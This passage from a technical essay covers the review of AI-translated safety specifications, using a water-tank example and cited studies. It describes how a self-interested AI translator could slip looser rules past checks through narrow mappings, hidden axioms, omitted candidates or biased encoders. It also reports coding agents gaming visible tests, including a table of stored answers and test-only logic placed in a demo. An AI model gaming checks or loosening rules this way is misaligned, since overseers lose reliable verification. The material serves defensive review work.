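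The relation must allow at least one old reading for every new state. A state with no readings passes automatically, so a translator could exempt the states that matter by leaving out their readings. The range of readings can also be too narrow to match the physics, since water touching the heating element may be hotter than both T_top and T_bot.

Rules about change over time need extra care. Suppose the old specification also said that T may not rise by more than 5 °C in a minute. If the relation can pick T_bot at one moment and T_top at the next, a tank that stays at 60 °C at the bottom and 80 °C at the top can appear to warm by 20 °C. A better relation treats T as a weighted average of the two temperatures, with unknown but fixed weights. T can still be any value between them, but it changes only when at least one of them does.

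### The merged alarm and the redefined word

With the merged alarm, h has to map each ringing alarm to either gas or smoke. If h maps it to smoke, the solver accepts a 60-second deadline, but if h maps it to gas, the solver rejects any deadline over 10 seconds. With a relation that allows both, the solver accepts only deadlines of 10 seconds or less.

This problem resembles the split temperature but is worse. The split model records more than the old one did, so someone who learns the purpose of the limit can still find an exact translation. The merged model records less, and no deadline in it is faithful to the old rule. A solver can prove this by finding two situations that look identical in the new model but had different verdicts under the old rule, such as a shutdown 30 seconds after a gas alarm and one 30 seconds after a smoke alarm.

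The redefinition of "occupied" is easier to miss. A translator can map the old "occupied" to the new "occupied" because the words match, and the proof then succeeds. An accurate relation is wider because it allows for a visitor in a room without a badge. Under that relation, a rule passes only if it keeps the heater off permanently. Nobody would run the plant that way, so the result shows that the revised model lacks a variable the rule needs. An operator could narrow the relation by showing that nobody can enter without a badge, a claim someone can check by examining the doors.

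Matching classes by name does mislead translators in practice. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026) links several ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of classes with axioms about how the classes relate. Two of them are the Information Exchange Standard (IES), which UK defence and security systems use to exchange information about people, events and places, and the High Quality Data Model (HQDM), which underlies Britain's National Digital Twin. Both have a class called "event". In IES an event lasts for some time and has participants, whereas in HQDM it is an instantaneous boundary with no participants. The IES class actually corresponds to HQDM's "activity".

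Rovai started from an expert list of correspondences that included a warning about this pair. Two existing matching programs linked the two classes anyway, as did both language models in a small test on which they scored 6 and 7 out of 12. None of these systems had a stake in the result, but a translator with one could make the same link and, if caught, plausibly call it an honest mistake.

### Errors collect in the link

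*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much depends on the link. Its system looks for coding tasks whose tests contradict the written description. One AI agent turns the description into a Lean specification without seeing the tests, and another formalizes the tests. A third writes a "connector", which maps each tested scenario to the specification's inputs and so serves much the same purpose as a state mapping. Lean then checks a proof that the specification fails at least one of the tests.

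They ran four frontier models on 349 tasks whose tests they had altered to create a conflict, and audited 99 of the wrong verdicts. The connector caused 69% of these, wrong or overly narrow specifications caused 20%, and errors in copying the tests caused 8%. Lean's proof checking caused none.

By contrast, on a set of competition-style problems with human-written reference specifications, Lean proved 180 of 187 generated specifications equivalent to the reference in both directions, which covers both the no-loosening condition and its converse. The problems were simpler, which must account for some of the difference. Still, automated proof that two specifications agree seems well within reach once they describe the same thing in compatible terms.

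None of the models gained anything from a bad connector, so the 69% describes honest errors. Biyani and Dvijotham took two precautions that a reviewer of safety specifications could copy. First, the connector had to construct each input without using the result the test demanded. The equivalent for safety specifications would be to fix the mapping before anyone drafts the new rule, although a translator that plans ahead could still choose the mapping with a rule in mind. Second, the connector could report that a scenario had no faithful counterpart, and the system then returned "inconclusive". A translator facing the merged alarm needs the same option, because otherwise it must invent a deadline.

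### New facts in old words

The no-loosening condition compares the old and new rules assuming the revised model is correct. Suppose the translator keeps the variable T alongside the two new temperatures, keeps the rule T ≤ 80 word for word, and adds an axiom to the model that T never exceeds 80. The old and new rules are identical, so the condition holds. But the axiom makes the rule true whatever the controller does, so the verifier would certify a controller that never switches the heater off.

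Logicians can catch this by checking whether the enlarged theory is a conservative extension of the original, meaning that every statement in the old vocabulary that it proves was already provable in the original. The added axiom fails this test because the old model allowed T to reach 90.

The test also catches less obvious versions. One new axiom might limit the heater's output to at most 2 kilowatts, and another might set the tank's heat loss at 80 °C to at least 2 kilowatts. Each looks like an ordinary physical constant, but together they imply that a tank that starts below 80 °C never goes above it, which is a new statement about T.

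But a proof of conservativity doesn't show which mapping is correct. Suppose the new theory adds T_top, T_bot and the axiom that T is their mean. Take any temperature history that the old model allows, and let both new temperatures follow it exactly. The axiom holds throughout, so the new theory excludes no old history and can't prove anything new about T. The same argument works if the axiom makes T the maximum instead. Both extensions are therefore conservative, but the safety rule lets the top of the tank reach 90 if T is the mean and not if T is the maximum.

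Rovai similarly found that two quite different sets of links between real vocabularies could pass the same safety tests. A search guided by an automated reasoner produced 21 axioms linking IES and HQDM. These axioms implied no new relationships between classes within either vocabulary and made no class newly empty. LogMap, an existing matching tool, repaired the same expert list into a set of links that also passed both tests, but these links all ran in the reverse direction and included none of the five class equivalences that the reasoner could certify.

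A good revision often should prove new facts in old terms. If engineers fit a mechanical cut-out that trips at 75 °C, "T never exceeds 80" becomes true, and a model is out of date if it can't prove this. A strict ban on such proofs would stop revisions from adding anything about the quantities people already care about.

That objection seems right to me when the test is used to reject revisions automatically. The test is more useful for listing what changed. The reviewer can ask for the revision in two steps. The first adds new facts in the old vocabulary, each with its own evidence, such as a test record for the cut-out. The second introduces the new variables and must be conservative over the amended theory. Some discoveries can't be stated without the new variables, so the two steps can't always be fully separated. Even then, the reviewer can ask for every new consequence in the old vocabulary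 and the evidence for it.

Producing a complete list may be impossible. *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) notes that, for the widely used ontology language OWL 2 DL, no algorithm can decide in general whether one ontology conservatively extends another. People who link ontologies therefore check the weaker property that the combination creates no new statements of the form "every A is a B" between named classes of one original vocabulary. A reviewer of the tank could similarly check a fixed list of statements about T and the heater, but the list would miss any fact that nobody thought to include, such as "T never exceeds 80 on weekdays".

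### How often links between vocabularies add facts

*Detecting and Correcting Conservativity Principle Violations in Ontology-to-Ontology Mappings* (Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini, 2014) reports that links between ontologies often break this weaker property, even in reference sets that experts curated. In its worked example, from the oil and gas industry, an off-the-shelf program had proposed ten links between a vocabulary derived from a company database and one that engineers used to write queries.

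One of the links classified every exploration wellbore in the database as an exploration well. Another equated exploration wellbores with exploration boreholes. A reviewer could easily approve either link alone, but together they imply that every exploration borehole is an exploration well, which did not follow from the engineers' vocabulary. A query for wells would then return boreholes too, and a safety rule about wells would also cover boreholes, even though no one had edited the rule.

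Solimando and colleagues don't count a new statement as a violation if the two classes were already related or had a subclass in common. In their example, the database vocabulary said that every operator is a company, and the links add that every company is an operator. They exempt this addition, although they acknowledge that it could count as a violation and that it leads to others. If a rule said that only operators may open a valve, the merge would let any company open it. The exemption keeps the list of violations manageable for data integration, but it could hide the loosening that a safety reviewer is looking for.

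Their repair method removes links until most violations disappear. *Minimizing conservativity violations in ontology alignments* (Solimando, Jimenez-Ruiz and Guerrini, 2017) develops the approach further. This repair is inadequate for a safety specification, because removing every link would eliminate all violations but leave no way to apply the old rule to the new model.

### Rules that hold for the wrong reason

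Rovai shows that consistency, the usual check on a merged theory, guarantees little. Treating 13 of the experts' correspondences as strict equivalences produced a consistent merged theory, but one in which 100 more classes were provably empty, including the IES classes for people who are accused, arrested or witnesses. The merge also created 218 new statements about how classes within a single vocabulary relate.

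Any rule about an empty class holds automatically. "Every arrested person must see a lawyer" is true in that merged theory because the theory implies that nobody can be arrested, so a verifier would accept the rule for any system.

All 100 newly empty classes came from one link. HQDM already contained 39 provably empty classes before anyone linked it, and this link pointed to one of them. When Rovai redirected the link to a broader class, the number of newly empty classes fell to zero. A single bad link can therefore disable rules that seem unrelated to it, so the reviewer needs to recheck every rule after each change to the mapping.

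Vacuity checks look for rules that hold for reasons like this. In hardware verification, engineers replace part of a rule with something impossible and run the verifier again. Suppose a rule says the heater shuts down within 10 seconds of an alarm, and the reviewer replaces the shutdown with a condition that can never hold. If the verifier still proves the rule, no alarm ever rings in the model. For T ≤ 80, the reviewer can keep the rule and substitute a controller that leaves the heater on permanently. If the verifier certifies that too, something in the model other than the controller is keeping the temperature down. This may have a good explanation, such as the mechanical cut-out, but the reviewer should ask for it.

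These checks are easy to run, and I would run them on every translation, but they aren't much use against a translator that anticipates them. For example, the tank in a revised model might pass 80 only after 100 hours of continuous heating. The always-on controller would fail in this model, so the model would pass the vacuity check, but the rule would still be irrelevant in normal operation. The check only catches rules that never constrain the controller, so a translator can pass it with a rule that constrains the controller only in extreme cases.

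A proof can be vacuous even when the rule isn't. In one task that Biyani and Dvijotham describe, the altered test expected an error where the written description called for none. The Lean specification had no way to represent an error, so the connector declared that the test failed, regardless of what the test expected. Lean accepted the proof, and the verdict happened to be right. Biyani and Dvijotham audited 60 certificates that had reached correct verdicts and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. So a reviewer should also alter the old rule and confirm that the no-loosening proof breaks. If the proof still passes after T ≤ 80 is changed to T ≤ 20, it never used the rule.

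### Loosening through the dynamics

A translator can also leave the rules alone and change the model's dynamics. The no-loosening condition can miss this if it covers only the states that the revised model can reach. For example, the T_top rule passes even under the cautious relation when the new dynamics rule out a bottom hotter than the top. If the condition covers every state that the variables can describe, the solver finds a counterexample with the top at 70 and the bottom at 100, and the translator has to defend the claim that this can't happen. The condition should therefore cover all describable states, even though some counterexamples will be physically impossible.

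Even if the rule is good, the verifier's proof about the controller still relies on the model's dynamics. Suppose the translation is "maximum ≤ 80", and in the revised model each minute of heating warms the top and bottom of the tank by 3 °C. The verifier certifies a controller that heats the tank for three minutes from 70 °C, because the model predicts a final temperature of 79 °C. But if the heating element is at the base, and each minute really warms the bottom by 6 °C and the top hardly at all, the bottom reaches 88 °C. A test of the mean temperature would not detect the error, because the average warming is 3 °C a minute in both cases.

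The relevant check is whether the world model is a sound abstraction, meaning that it allows for everything a more detailed model says could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues define this for a detailed model with states X and dynamics f, and a simpler model with states A and dynamics g. A relation a gives, for each detailed state, the simpler states that can describe it. The simpler model is a sound abstraction if

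f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

where the compositions read from left to right. On the left, the detailed model takes a step and a then describes the result in simpler terms. On the right, a describes the starting state first and the simpler model takes the step. The symbol ⪯ says roughly that the left side includes no outcome that the right side leaves out. If so, a proof that covers every behaviour of the simpler model also covers the detailed one.

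For the tank, the detailed model could be a simulation of the water flow. After one minute of heating from 70 °C, it gives 70 °C at the top and 76 °C at the bottom, but the revised model allows only 73 °C at both, so the check fails at the first step. A sound version might let the top rise by any amount from 0 to 3 °C a minute and the bottom by 3 to 6 °C. The verifier would then certify one minute of heating, which reaches 76 °C at most, and reject two minutes, which could reach 82 °C.

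Someone other than the translator has to supply the detailed model, because otherwise the check still depends on trusting the translator. The old world model is a poor substitute, since its mistakes may be the reason for the revision. Here it assumed perfect mixing, so it would have matched the faulty dynamics. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a very ambitious option, a world model that is formally verified as a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics, but they expect it to require an immense amount of computation. An independent simulation or a record of measurements is more realistic for most plants. The relation a needs the same scrutiny as h, because it also maps between two descriptions of the world.

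### What a self-interested translator can still choose

Suppose the reviewer requires a cautious relation, a no-loosening proof over every describable state, a list of new facts in the old vocabulary, vacuity checks and an independent simulation to test the dynamics. The translator would then have a good chance of being caught if it dropped a rule or hid a convenient axiom behind identical wording. It could still argue for a narrower relation, and the argument may be persuasive and wrong. It may also know which states the simulation covers poorly and make optimistic predictions about them.

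The AI system can also choose the new model's variables. If the new model adds steam pressure, which the old specification doesn't cover, a translation that ignores pressure loosens nothing. The no-loosening condition therefore preserves old protections but can't show that a new one is needed.

If the second specification is no looser than the first, and the third is no looser than the second, then the third is no looser than the first under the combined mapping. But errors in the mappings can add up over a long series of revisions. If each of ten revisions understates the water temperature by another half a degree, an error people might easily tolerate from a sensor, the limit ends up 5 °C too high even though all ten proofs are valid. To catch this, the reviewer has to check the combined mapping against the original thermometer as well as checking the latest step.

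Excessive strictness worries me most. A translator can propose merging the alarms and honestly submit the 10-second deadline for both, which passes every no-loosening check. The plant then shuts down whenever a smoke alarm takes more than 10 seconds to sort out, and after a few weeks the operators ask for 60 seconds. They are entitled to change the policy, so the no-loosening condition no longer applies, and gas alarms lose their 10-second limit. The converse condition would have flagged the lost smoke allowance at the start, which is a good reason to require it even though added strictness looks harmless.

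## Compare the old and new specifications on shared scenarios

A reviewer may find it hard to say whether a general state mapping, such as "T is the mean of the two temperatures", is right. Specific situations are often easier to judge. An engineer who knows the tank can probably tell whether 90 °C at the top and 60 °C at the bottom is acceptable without deciding how to define T. The reviewer therefore runs both specifications on a scenario library, which is a collection of such situations, each with a verdict that people have agreed on.

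### Running the comparison

Each entry in the library describes a situation and records whether it is acceptable, who decided that, and why. The reviewer then takes four steps:

1. Express the situation in the variables of each model.
2. Run the old specification on the old description and the new specification on the new one.
3. Compare both results with the agreed verdict.
4. Find the cause of every disagreement.

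If only the new specification gives the wrong verdict, either the translation is faulty or someone has described the situation incorrectly in the new variables. If only the old one is wrong, the revision may have fixed an old mistake, and the people responsible for the rule should confirm that they want the change. If both are wrong, the translator has copied an existing fault. Running specifications also catches errors that reading them misses, as Agarwal and colleagues found with their AI judge.

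Entries should use plain descriptions or raw sensor readings, because the revised model may keep a variable's name but change its meaning. Suppose an entry uses the old model's variable and reads "occupied, heater on: forbidden". The revised model has a variable with the same name, and both specifications forbid the situation, so the reviewer sees no disagreement. If the entry instead reads "a visitor without a badge is in the room and the heater is on: forbidden", the revised model classifies the room as unoccupied and the new specification allows the heater, so the reviewer can see that the variable was redefined.

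A reviewer can use the library to detect the merged alarm before anyone translates the rule. A short program can search for pairs of entries that have the same description in the new model but opposite verdicts, such as equally late shutdowns after a gas alarm and a smoke alarm. If it finds any, the reviewer can send the model back.

### Verdicts the old specification can't supply

The three candidate translations of the tank rule agree on the five well-mixed states and differ only where the old rule has no value:

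| Top, bottom (°C) | Maximum ≤ 80 | Mean ≤ 80 | T_top ≤ 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| 90, 90 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 90, 60 | forbidden | accepted | forbidden |
| 60, 90 | forbidden | accepted | accepted |

A new verdict on (90, 60) distinguishes the mean rule from the other two. If that verdict is "forbidden", a second verdict, on (60, 90), distinguishes the maximum from T_top. Well-mixed scenarios cannot distinguish the three rules, however many are used.

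Someone other than the translator should supply those verdicts. A materials test or the manufacturer's data can show whether the lining deteriorates at 90 °C. Whoever is responsible for the rule, such as the plant's safety engineer or a regulator, should decide whether that much damage is acceptable, preferably after consulting the original hazard analysis. Another AI system could gather the evidence, but if it also gives the verdict, the library only measures whether two AI systems agree.

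When nobody knows what an entry should be, it can read "undecided", and the new specification should forbid the situation until someone decides. The plant loses some flexibility, but the translator can't fill the gap in its own favor. The undecided entries also form a list of open questions, which is more useful than confident guesses.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the reviewer draws n situations independently and at random from some source, and the new specification disagrees with the correct verdict on a fraction p of the situations in that source. The chance of seeing no disagreement at all is

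(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of finding no disagreement in n scenarios falls to 5% when the true disagreement rate is about 3/n. So if the old and new specifications agree on all n scenarios, we can be 95% confident that their disagreement rate is at most about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 scenarios.

Random tests can easily miss rare errors. If the new specification is wrong in 1 scenario in 10,000, a run of 1,000 random scenarios has about a 90% chance of missing the error (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A 95% chance of finding it takes about 30,000 scenarios. Errors this rare can matter, since the example specification in Dalrymple's thesis caps the probability of harm at 1 in 10,000. Where the old specification applies, a computer can quickly compare it with the new one on 30,000 scenarios. But people would have to judge the states that the old model couldn't describe, and they can't judge 30,000 of them.

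The bound also holds only for scenarios drawn from the same source as the tested ones. Plant logs are the obvious source, but consecutive readings are nearly identical, so 300 readings from one afternoon may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent scenarios. More seriously, the new controller will behave differently from the old one. The state (90, 60) might occur once in 10,000 old readings, yet a controller that saves energy under the mean rule could hold the tank there all day.

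Logs are also biased towards looser specifications. The old controller obeyed the old rule, so its logs contain hardly any forbidden situations, and a specification that accepts everything would give the same result as the old one in almost every logged case.

A C compiler written by an AI system had this kind of blind spot. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined a 186,000-line compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had checked it against a standard suite of more than 900 programs, all of them valid, so the suite never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. The compiler passed more than 97% of tests that used valid programs with new combinations of features. But it silently compiled invalid programs that the established compiler GCC rejects, including one that passes three arguments to a function with two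 parameters.

A scenario library therefore needs plenty of forbidden situations, taken from incident reports, hazard analyses and simulations in which the controller ignores the rule. The reviewer should calculate a separate upper bound on the share of these that the new specification accepts. If it accepts none of 300 forbidden situations drawn at random from one source, it probably accepts at most 1% of the forbidden situations in that source. Mixing them with thousands of routine readings would hide a much higher rate of wrongly accepted situations.

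### Measuring coverage

Developers of self-driving cars also test against libraries of stored scenarios and have tried to measure what those libraries leave out. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) describes several measures from earlier research. Some assess how fully the library covers the range of each scenario's parameters, such as speed or distance. Another counts the distinct sequences of manoeuvres by a nearby road user. Others compare the library with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is supposed to work.

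All of these depend on someone's choice of variables. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of methods for finding dangerous situations, notes that clusters of similar scenarios represent the possible situations well only if the numerical features used to form them are complete.

In the tank example, a library with one entry for each value of T covers every state the old model can describe. After the revision, the same library covers only five of 25 states, or 20%. The reviewer should recalculate coverage in the new variables after every revision and request new verdicts if it drops sharply. Even a library with all 25 states would not expose a translation that raised the limit from 80 °C to 89 °C, because no state in the grid has a temperature between 80 °C and 90 °C.

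### When the translator has seen the scenarios

The 3/n bound assumes that the choice of specification did not depend on the scenarios. A translator with access to the library can write a specification that matches every stored verdict and gives arbitrary verdicts in all other situations. A clean run is then certain, however large p is. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training or repeated attempts can select specifications that fit the library.

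Coding agents provide the best evidence, because developers often judge their work by tests the agents can see. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined features but required only behavior included in the written description.

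Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the two pass rates. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size was only a rough predictor of the gap.

In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The surrounding search procedure kept whichever program did best on the visible tests, so it kept the table. An operator who asks for ten translations and keeps the one that best matches the library runs a similar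 search.

Much of the gap looks like ordinary failure, although Zhao and colleagues call all of it "reward hacking". Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote each feature separately and the features broke when a test combined them. For this reason, one database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Either way, some of a reviewer's scenarios should combine rules, such as a gas alarm in an occupied room while the top of the tank is too hot.

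When agents could see harder tests that combined features, the gap shrank on some tasks and grew on others. It fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

Showing a translator some of the scenarios can still help. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares how well coding agents extend code built by other agents and code built by people. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher on both kinds of code when they could see the tests from earlier requests. The tests for each new feature stayed hidden. An honest translator can learn what a rule is for from the scenarios it sees, but the reviewer needs scenarios the translator hasn't seen to judge the result.

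### When the translator writes the encoding

Someone also has to write the encoder, the program that expresses each scenario in the new model's variables. If the translator writes it, a loose specification can pass the comparison even on scenarios the translator has never seen.

Suppose the translator submits "T_top ≤ 80", and its encoder sets T_top to the hotter of the two readings, on the grounds that the top is normally the hottest part. The rule then gives the same verdicts as the maximum rule on every scenario, hidden or not. But in the running plant, T_top comes from the sensor at the top, so the state (60, 90) fails in the library but passes in the plant.

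Something similar happened in an experiment at Microsoft. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (*Building to the Test*, 2026) asked two coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a package of reusable components. Tests can't operate such a package directly, so they ran on a demo application that was supposed to call it. Each agent made three attempts without access to the 222 tests and six in which it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

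Without the tests, each of the six attempts produced a real but unfinished package that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With the tests available, 11 of 12 attempts passed 221 or 222. In the other, the agent never ran the tests, and its package passed 161. But in 7 of the 12, the agent put some of the required behaviour in the demo and left the corresponding part of the package unused or missing. One agent delivered a single 1,758-line demo file and no package.

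The experiment covered only two agents and one task, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often. The Claude agent also passed all 222 tests with a working package in each of the three attempts where its instructions described the tests as an aid and not the goal. The GPT agent had the same instructions and still bypassed the package in both attempts where it ran the tests.

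Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz confirmed the problem by disabling parts of the package. In one GPT attempt, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after they disabled the package's resizing code. In a Claude attempt where the demo did use the package, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. A reviewer can run an equivalent check by replacing the new specification with one that accepts everything. If any scenario is still judged forbidden, the encoder or the surrounding program is producing that verdict.

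This wouldn't catch the encoder that reports the hotter reading as T_top, because the result still depends partly on the specification. A better protection is to store raw sensor readings and pass them through the same code that supplies the variables in the running plant. For situations without sensor data, someone other than the translator should write the encoding. The connectors in Biyani and Dvijotham's system did much the same job and were its main source of error.

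### Keeping some scenarios hidden

Hiding the scenarios from the translator restores the 3/n bound, as long as the translator learns nothing about them. In practice it will learn something, because a request for another attempt reveals that its last translation failed on them.

The cost of this is easy to estimate. Suppose the translator could end up submitting any of K specifications. The chance that at least one of them has a disagreement rate above p and still passes all n scenarios is at most

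K(1 − p)ⁿ

Keeping this below 5% requires n to be about (3 + ln K)/p. The table gives the number of scenarios needed for a 1% bound.

| What the translator learns | K | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing before its only attempt | 1 | 300 |
| Only "fail" after each attempt, up to ten attempts | 10 | 530 |
| The whole library, with a million specifications to choose from | 1,000,000 | 1,700 |

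In the middle row, every answer before the last is "fail", so the answers can lead the translator to at most ten different submissions. The last row is encouraging because its bound holds even for a translator that has seen everything. But someone must choose the million permitted specifications before drawing the scenarios, and a long specification has far more than a million possible versions. If the text contains 1,000 independent yes-or-no choices, the number of scenarios needed rises to about 70,000.

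*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) develops this idea for scientists who keep testing new hypotheses on the same data. They may analyse their training data freely, but they can consult the hidden data only through an algorithm that limits what they learn. The guarantee holds because a short record can describe the whole exchange. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a version that returns only yes or no.

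A reviewer who follows this advice strictly can't explain why a translation failed, which makes honest mistakes hard to fix. One compromise is to reveal the scenario that exposed the fault, move it to the visible part of the library and replace it with a new one. Each disclosure uses up a verdict, so a plant whose model changes every month will need a steady supply of them.

Hiding scenarios also does nothing about situations that nobody included. If every hidden state is well mixed, all three tank translations pass.

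### Asking someone else to write scenarios

People with no stake in the translation may think of situations that whoever wrote it overlooked, especially if they earn something for finding a fault, as the Codeforces contestants did. A plant operator could pay outside engineers for each confirmed loosening. The engineers should see the list of new variables, because a variable missing from the old rule is a likely place for a gap.

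Outside authors won't reliably find a gap that depends on an unusual combination of numbers. They will probably think of a visitor without a badge, but perhaps not of a 2 °C change in the limit that applies after the heater has run for more than an hour.

### Searching for situations where two candidates differ

A solver can find a rare gap as easily as a common one, because it searches the logic of the specifications and ignores how often each situation occurs. Given two candidate translations φ₁ and φ₂, it looks for a state that satisfies

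(φ₁ and not φ₂) or (φ₂ and not φ₁)

Both candidates use the new model's variables, so the search needs no state mapping. For the mean and maximum rules, it might return (90, 60). A person then decides whether that state is acceptable, and either answer rules out at least one candidate.

Comparing many candidates in pairs takes too many questions. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a system that asks about all of them together. A language model turns a written requirement into many candidate formulas. ARTEMIS then looks for a distinguishing trace, a sequence of events that some candidates allow and others forbid, and prefers one that splits the candidates as evenly as possible. Each answer can remove about half of them. In one example with nine candidates, ARTEMIS needed three questions, while comparing pairs could have taken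 eight. It also breaks each requirement into parts, so a person has to consider only a few variables at a time.

The team tested ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements for systems including a medical ventilator, an aircraft autopilot and robots in nuclear facilities. No requirement took more than 11 questions, whereas an earlier pairwise method took up to 93. On average, the earlier method took only 1.74 times as many questions as ARTEMIS, because many requirements had few candidates. Finding a trace took 19 seconds on average and about 40 minutes in the worst case.

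These figures do not account for human error. Mendoza and colleagues simulated the user by answering every question from a formula written by experts, so the answers were always consistent with a reasonable reading. A real engineer who answers one question wrongly could permanently eliminate the right candidate. A cautious reviewer could repeat some questions or ask a second person.

The right candidate may also be missing from the list. For about 14% of the requirements, the language model produced no plausible formula within 1,000 attempts. The comparison with the pairwise method avoided this problem by adding the experts' formulas to the candidates.

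A translator could easily exploit this to get a looser rule adopted. Suppose the correct rule for the tank is "maximum ≤ 80", but the translator offers only the mean rule and the T_top rule. The solver presents (90, 60), and the engineer forbids it, which eliminates the mean rule. Only the T_top rule remains, so the questions stop. The engineer answered correctly but still ends up with a rule that accepts a bottom temperature of 100 °C.

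Using several translators makes such an omission less likely, although they can all make the same mistake. In *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), two language models, each run at two settings, translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving code into temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another. The four first drafts had the same meaning for only a quarter of the sections. The system then found sequences of events that some drafts allowed and others didn't, asked a language model which ones the law allowed, and fed the answers back until the drafts converged.

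They converged for 107 sections. One of the resulting formulas was trivially true, so no driver could violate it. For each of the other 106, people judged whether one trace that the formula forbids really breaks the law, and they agreed that it did in 89 cases (84%). But this test detects only formulas that are too strict. A formula that forbids one clear violation and allows a dozen others would pass, so the 84% doesn't show whether the formulas are too loose. Saha and colleagues recognise that one trace can't establish the correctness of a whole formula, and suggest adding more traces, including ones that the formula accepts.

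For a safety specification, the traces that a formula accepts matter more than the traces it rejects. The reviewer can also add candidates that the translator had no reason to offer, such as the same rule with a lower limit, with each exception removed, or with the maximum in place of the mean. If the solver finds a state that the translator's rule accepts and one of these stricter variants forbids, the engineer judges that state. In the tank example, adding "maximum ≤ 80" to the translator's two candidates leads the solver to the state (60, 90), and the engineer can eliminate the T_top rule by marking that one state "forbidden".

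## Translate the new specification back and compare it with the original

A round-trip check tests the whole text at once, while scenarios test a translation at chosen points. Someone translates the new specification back into the terms of the old world model and compares the result with the original. Translators check ordinary documents the same way, and the method has a similar appeal here because the reviewer doesn't have to think of situations or read the new variables fluently.

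The new specification can be translated back into the old model's variables, where a solver compares the two formulas, or into plain language, where a person or a language model compares the two sentences.

### Back to the old variables

Suppose the translator has turned T ≤ 80 into "mean ≤ 80". To go back, someone has to restate the new rule in terms of T. The old model treats the tank as well mixed, so the obvious method is to replace both T_top and T_bot with T:

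(T + T)/2 ≤ 80, which simplifies to T ≤ 80

The mean rule translates back to T ≤ 80, which the solver confirms is equivalent to the original, so the rule passes. But "maximum ≤ 80" and "T_top ≤ 80" also translate back to T ≤ 80. The round trip tests the new rule only on well-mixed states, where all the candidates agree. The reviewer gets a valid proof of equivalence, but it doesn't cover the other states.

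A more cautious back-translation allows every old reading that an accepted state might have produced, so it is another form of the no-loosening condition. The mean rule accepts a top of 100 with a bottom of 60, so it translates back into a rule that allows T = 100, and the solver reports it as looser than the original.

The simple version still catches some faults. If the translator writes 89 for 80, the rule translates back to T ≤ 89. If it merges the alarms under a 60-second deadline, the rule translates back to 60 seconds for both gas and smoke, and the solver finds the late gas shutdown that the old rule forbade.

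A program should translate the specification back by substitution, because a language model may correct an error in the rule as it translates. For *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke steps of mathematical reasoning and asked eight AI systems to translate them into Lean. Many systems "silently corrected" the broken steps into statements that Lean could prove. In one case the translator changed a variable from a real number to a natural number, which made an assumption impossible to satisfy, so the false conclusion followed automatically. General-purpose models did this much less than models fine-tuned for translation. A language model translating the alarm rule back could likewise write 10 seconds instead of 60, either because it has seen the old rule or because 60 is an implausible value for gas, and this would hide the fault.

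If the program translates "heater off while occupied" back by replacing the new "occupied" with the old one, the result matches the original even though the word's meaning has changed. The program has to expand the new definition first, which gives "heater off while a sensor detects a staff badge". The old model has no variable for badges, so the program can't translate this back, and the reviewer learns that "occupied" has changed its meaning.

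### Back to plain language

Suppose the original requirement reads "keep the water at or below 80 °C". An accurate back-translation of the mean rule is "the average of the top and bottom temperatures must not exceed 80 °C". The reviewer could ask about the new word "average". But the original doesn't say whether the limit applies to the average or the hottest point, so a judge who has only the two sentences could reasonably accept them as equivalent.

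The translator can also remove the clue by defining a variable called water_temperature as the mean and writing the rule as water_temperature ≤ 80. The natural back-translation is then "the water temperature must not exceed 80 °C", which matches the original almost word for word. The "occupied" rule passes the comparison for the same reason.

Translating a specification back into English can unintentionally hide a difference from the original. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that turns written descriptions of Java methods into formal assertions. One language model describes each candidate assertion in English, and a second, the judge, compares that description with the original, clause by clause in both directions. In the paper's example, an element inserted into a list should afterwards be found at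 the chosen position. One candidate failed when the inserted element was null, Java's marker for "no object". Its English description stated that the two elements were equal, and the judge gave it a perfect score of 1.0. The judge did detect an error in another candidate, which wrongly excluded insertion at the end of the list, and scored it 0.525.

In that example, "equal" had two formal meanings, just as "water temperature" can mean the average or the maximum. To reduce this ambiguity, the reviewer can have every defined term expanded down to sensors and physical quantities before the back-translation. It also helps if the original requirement includes its purpose. If it reads "no part of the lining may touch water above 80 °C", the word "average" in the back-translation is clearly a mismatch.

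### Two hundred Texas rules, there and back

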